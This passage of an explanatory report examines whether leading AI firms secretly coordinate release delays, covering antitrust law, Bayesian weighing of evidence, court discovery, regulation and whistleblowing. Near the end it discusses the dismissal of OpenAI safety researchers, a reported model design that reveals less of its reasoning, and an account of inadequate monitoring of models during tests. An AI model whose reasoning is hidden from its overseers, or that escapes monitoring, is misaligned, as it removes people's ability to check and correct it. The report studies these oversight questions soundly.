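Current and former competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading firms from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that current law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan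 Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

These officials agree more than their parties usually do, but they described safety cooperation in general and did not approve a joint slowdown. Someone who heard only that "no exemption is needed" could easily mistake it for permission to make the kind of agreement that the subscribers are suing over.

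Woodward mentioned a possible model, the FTC and Justice Department's April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. It explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack, without raising antitrust concerns. It did not cover competitively sensitive matters such as output or strategic plans, so it does not settle whether AI firms may agree on when to release a model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing such technical information. But it did not permit them to exchange information about "future competitive planning", a phrase that fits a release schedule fairly well.

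The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it reduces the potential damages for firms that notify the government. AI firms could use it to build safety tests together, but it would be a poor fit for a promise by each firm to do less of its own research.

A waiver from an agency might not have prevented the subscribers' suit either. The FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue, and a court may find their reasoning persuasive, but they cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. Only Congress can create a full exemption, and some members oppose one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google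 made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026).

His objection is that the companies would use the exemption to stifle competition. This is a serious risk, because firms that write a common safety standard can choose one they already meet. A company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford a standard that costs $50 million a year to meet, but that cost could ruin a small company. The risk depends on who writes the standard and what it covers. An exemption that let firms share details of a dangerous flaw, and required them to tell smaller developers too, would not shield the large firms from competition.

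The White House accord of 29 September did not exempt its signatories from antitrust law. Its clause on regular meetings shows that the president wanted the companies to discuss safety standards, but official encouragement is a weak defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

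Firms that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe in writing what they plan to do together, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It normally publishes the request and its answer, so the procedure is poorly suited to firms that want to keep a slowdown secret.

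## What evidence would confirm or refute hidden coordination

Rival firms that had secretly agreed to delay their models would be unlikely to tell the Justice Department. Outsiders therefore have to judge from delays, remarks, leaks and court records, and most of this evidence would exist even without an agreement.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

A fact supports hidden coordination only if it is more likely with coordination than without it. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A person's odds of coordination after learning the fact should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

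The numbers in this example are invented. A journalist starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the leading firms are secretly coordinating, a probability of about 5%. She then learns that several firms delayed models at about the same time. She estimates that the probability of such delays is 0.9 if the firms are coordinating and 0.6 if they are only reacting to the same shocks. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two, 1.5, which raises them to 1.5 to 20, a probability of about 7%.

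Suppose she instead obtains a document in which two rivals trade secret release dates so that they can delay together. Coordinating firms might write nothing down or keep it well hidden, so the chance of her getting such a document if they were coordinating is only 0.3. If they weren't, it would have to be a forgery or something she had misread, and the chance is 0.005. The first chance is 60 times the second, so her odds of 1 to 20 become 3 to 1. This document alone raises the probability of coordination from about 5% to 75%.

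The result also depends on where she started.

| Starting odds | Starting probability | After similar delays | After the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 1 to 5 | 17% | 23% | 92% |
| 1 to 20 | 5% | 7% | 75% |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 1.5% | 38% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 6% |

Someone who thought a pact almost impossible could reasonably still doubt it after seeing the document, and would probably suspect a forgery.

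The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.005, which may be too low for even a slightly vague document. In August 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and some colleagues wrote a proposal that AI companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people. The Wall Street Journal described it in an article that Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A page from that proposal could, on its own, look like part of a secret pact, although the proposal concerned safety, not release dates. If the chance of an innocent explanation were 0.05, the ratio would fall to 6 and the journalist's estimate would end at 23%.

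An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios for two pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Five articles that repeat one insider's story count as one account.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The popular belief has five parts: a firm delayed a capability, it did so deliberately, it wanted to limit backlash, it agreed on the delay with others, and they concealed the agreement. The table lists evidence of an agreement from weakest to strongest. "Strong" means good evidence of this kind could nearly settle the point by itself.

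| Evidence | Delay | Choice | Backlash motive | Agreement | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Strong, if the date the model was ready is known | Weak | None | Weak | None |
| Public remarks | Strong, if the firm admits it | Strong, if the firm admits it | Weak | Weak | None |
| Anonymous accounts | Some | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Internal decision records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
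| Sworn testimony from a participant | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Messages between firms | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Strong |

Public remarks can show what a firm admits, but they are poor evidence of why it acted. In May 2024, Jan Leike left OpenAI and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman responded that they did not know when future models would meet their safety bar and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). This shows that they were willing to accept delays, but it does not establish that OpenAI delayed anything.

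Anonymous accounts can be more informative, especially if separate reporters hear the same thing. In The Seattle Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, from early 2023, people with knowledge of OpenAI recalled that executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, because some leaders feared that rivals would release one before GPT-4 was ready. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reported that in June 2026 four people told Reuters that OpenAI had heard about a chatbot at Anthropic and that Altman had immediately ordered a competing product. The two accounts are consistent, though some of the same people may have spoken to both news organisations.

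Internal records are better evidence of motive than later explanations because employees write them before anyone has to defend the decision. But a record from one firm can only suggest an agreement. A note that a rival "will wait until June" may report a promise, a rumour or a guess. The best evidence of an agreement is an exchange in which one firm makes an offer and the other accepts it.

A participant who testifies under oath can speak about all five parts and describe conversations that nobody wrote down. Testimony ranks below messages here because witnesses forget, and some have an interest in the outcome.

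### What would count against the claim

If finding the document would raise the probability of coordination, failing to find it must lower that probability. In the example, the chance of finding nothing is 0.7 with coordination and 0.995 without it, so the journalist's probability falls from about 5% to 3.4%. The change is small because she was unlikely to find the document even if there was coordination. If a court-ordered search of executives' messages had a 0.8 chance of finding a real pact and found nothing, her probability would fall from about 5% to about 1%.

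A lack of evidence can't support the claim of a pact, though some believers reply that it shows how well the firms are hiding it. If finding a document and finding none both supported the claim, it would be impossible to test. The journalist has about a 2% chance of getting the document, which would raise her estimate to 75%, and a 98% chance of getting nothing, which would lower it to 3.4%. The weighted average of those results is about 5%, the estimate she started with. If both results were going to raise her estimate, she should have raised it before she looked. Good concealment is a reason to lower the estimate only slightly when she finds nothing, but not a reason to raise it.

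Several findings would count against hidden coordination:

- internal records in which each firm sets its release dates from its own test results and chip supplies;
- messages in which executives are surprised by a rival's launch;
- a firm bringing a launch forward because it has heard that a rival is close;
- a full search of the leading firms' communications that finds no exchange of release plans.

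If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT because of a rival. Anthropic was still holding back Claude, a decision its founders have told investors they would make again, according to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's haste is strong evidence against a pact between the two firms in late 2022, but their behaviour could have changed in the four years since.

### What the courts have brought out

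Courts have the strongest power to obtain private messages. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The chatbot subscribers will normally have to defeat a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

Discovery can reach beyond a company's own email accounts to messages its executives send from accounts at other companies. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails were open to disclosure in his company xAI's antitrust dispute with Apple and OpenAI (HNGN, *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails*, 2026).

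The public usually sees much less than the lawyers do, because judges let companies keep trade secrets confidential. Some records emerge only years later. In September 2026, nearly three years after the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, newly unsealed evidence showed that employees of both companies had privately warned that AI products could replace journalism (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). Similar records linking concern about public anger to a decision about a launch date would be good evidence for the third part of the popular belief.

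Musk's suit against OpenAI produced the largest set of private records about a leading AI firm. He accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, and a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The parties were fighting over money and control, so they had little reason to present evidence about release dates. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists exhibits from the first days of the trial, a few of which are relevant.

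OpenAI's founders privately planned to restrict dangerous releases before the company existed. In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board that would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that as the company got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." These emails show that OpenAI's leaders expected to withhold scientific results and had a motive for openness that they did not advertise, but the emails do not mention getting the public used to AI.

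Two other exhibits involve rivals. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI proprietary was wrong. He planned to reassure them. The competitors were privately discussing public opinion about secrecy in general, and neither offered to delay anything. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, urged him to find a way to slow down Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk doubted that he could. Her message shows a wish to slow a rival, possibly just to win, rather than an agreement with that rival.

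Testimony about launches suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry. Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip its internal safety board (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati now runs a competitor, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

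This evidence ends well before 2026, so it can't rule out a recent agreement, but it does show why court records are useful. Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published a heavily redacted version of one of the emails in 2024, a December 2018 exchange about competing with Google. In the full version, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was "not executing nearly fast enough".

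### Competition authorities and safety regulators

Competition authorities can demand documents before they sue anyone and reward a firm that confesses. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to report it and cooperate can avoid criminal charges. If that firm also helps the customers who sue, it owes them their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The department keeps the applicant's identity confidential, so an AI firm could already have confessed without the public knowing. The department's criminal cases usually involve price fixing, rigged bids and divided markets, so a firm unsure whether a joint delay is a crime would have less reason to confess. The European Commission can cancel the first firm's fine, as it did for Daimler, and it eventually publishes its decision with business secrets removed.

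California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. The report must give the release date, but not the date when training ended or staff began using the model, so readers can't use it to calculate the gap between either date and release. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could alert officials to a model that the public doesn't know about, but they need not explain why the firm hasn't released it, and the state may keep them out of public records.

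SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A firm that agreed with a rival to wait and then told the public its model was too dangerous to release might break this rule as well as antitrust law.

The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the European market. Firms publish only a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the law behind the code, has allowed the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate models itself, but the Commission must protect trade secrets. It is doubtful whether the law covers a model that a firm keeps entirely for its own staff. Neither the European nor the Californian rules require a firm to report what it has told its rivals about release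 dates.

### Evaluators and employees

Embedded evaluators could notice that a finished model was unused, but they are much less likely to see a promise between chief executives. Anthropic told its staff they may share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture, the internal design of its systems. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, assess its safety systems in a pilot, but METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. An evaluator may therefore learn something important that it isn't allowed to publish.

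Employees could learn of an agreement directly, and the law protects them better if they go to the authorities than if they go to the press. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, federal officials or suitable people inside the company. A pact to withhold a harmless model would probably not qualify as a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law covers reports to officials of any suspected illegal act. The federal Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees who report criminal cartels, but not those who planned and initiated the offence. The few people who know about a pact may well have arranged it, which would exclude them from this protection.

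Private contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers contained a promise not to criticise the company. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reported that the company then dropped the clause and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares for refusing to sign. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later.

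### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats on the encrypted app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

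OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company wrote that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

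The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the company had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three denied being The Information's source and wrote that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

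Wang's case is especially unclear. She said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it. The spokeswoman told the newspaper that the access was not the problem, but did not explain what was.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, TheZvi wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons it could not easily share.

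The dispute was about safety monitoring and model design, and the researchers have not described it as a fight over withheld products. They had worked with outside investigators and on commitments across companies, and they criticised OpenAI publicly after losing their jobs. If they had known of a secret pact to delay releases, they would have had good reason to mention it. Their silence about one is only weak evidence against a pact, because a few executives could have kept it from them.

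The case has probably made employees' later silence weaker evidence against hidden coordination. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, evaluators will hear less even where companies give them access. Korbak called disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. If executives at rival firms use them, courts may lack evidence too, since a search of the executives' phones may find nothing. The four firms in the subscribers' suit now have a legal duty to preserve relevant messages, but they can't recover those that disappeared before they had reason to expect a lawsuit.

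On 29 October, a group of 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers also cited a New York Times account of an earlier warning. According to that account, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but a dated copy of the exchange would be an internal record of managers trying to avoid delaying a release.
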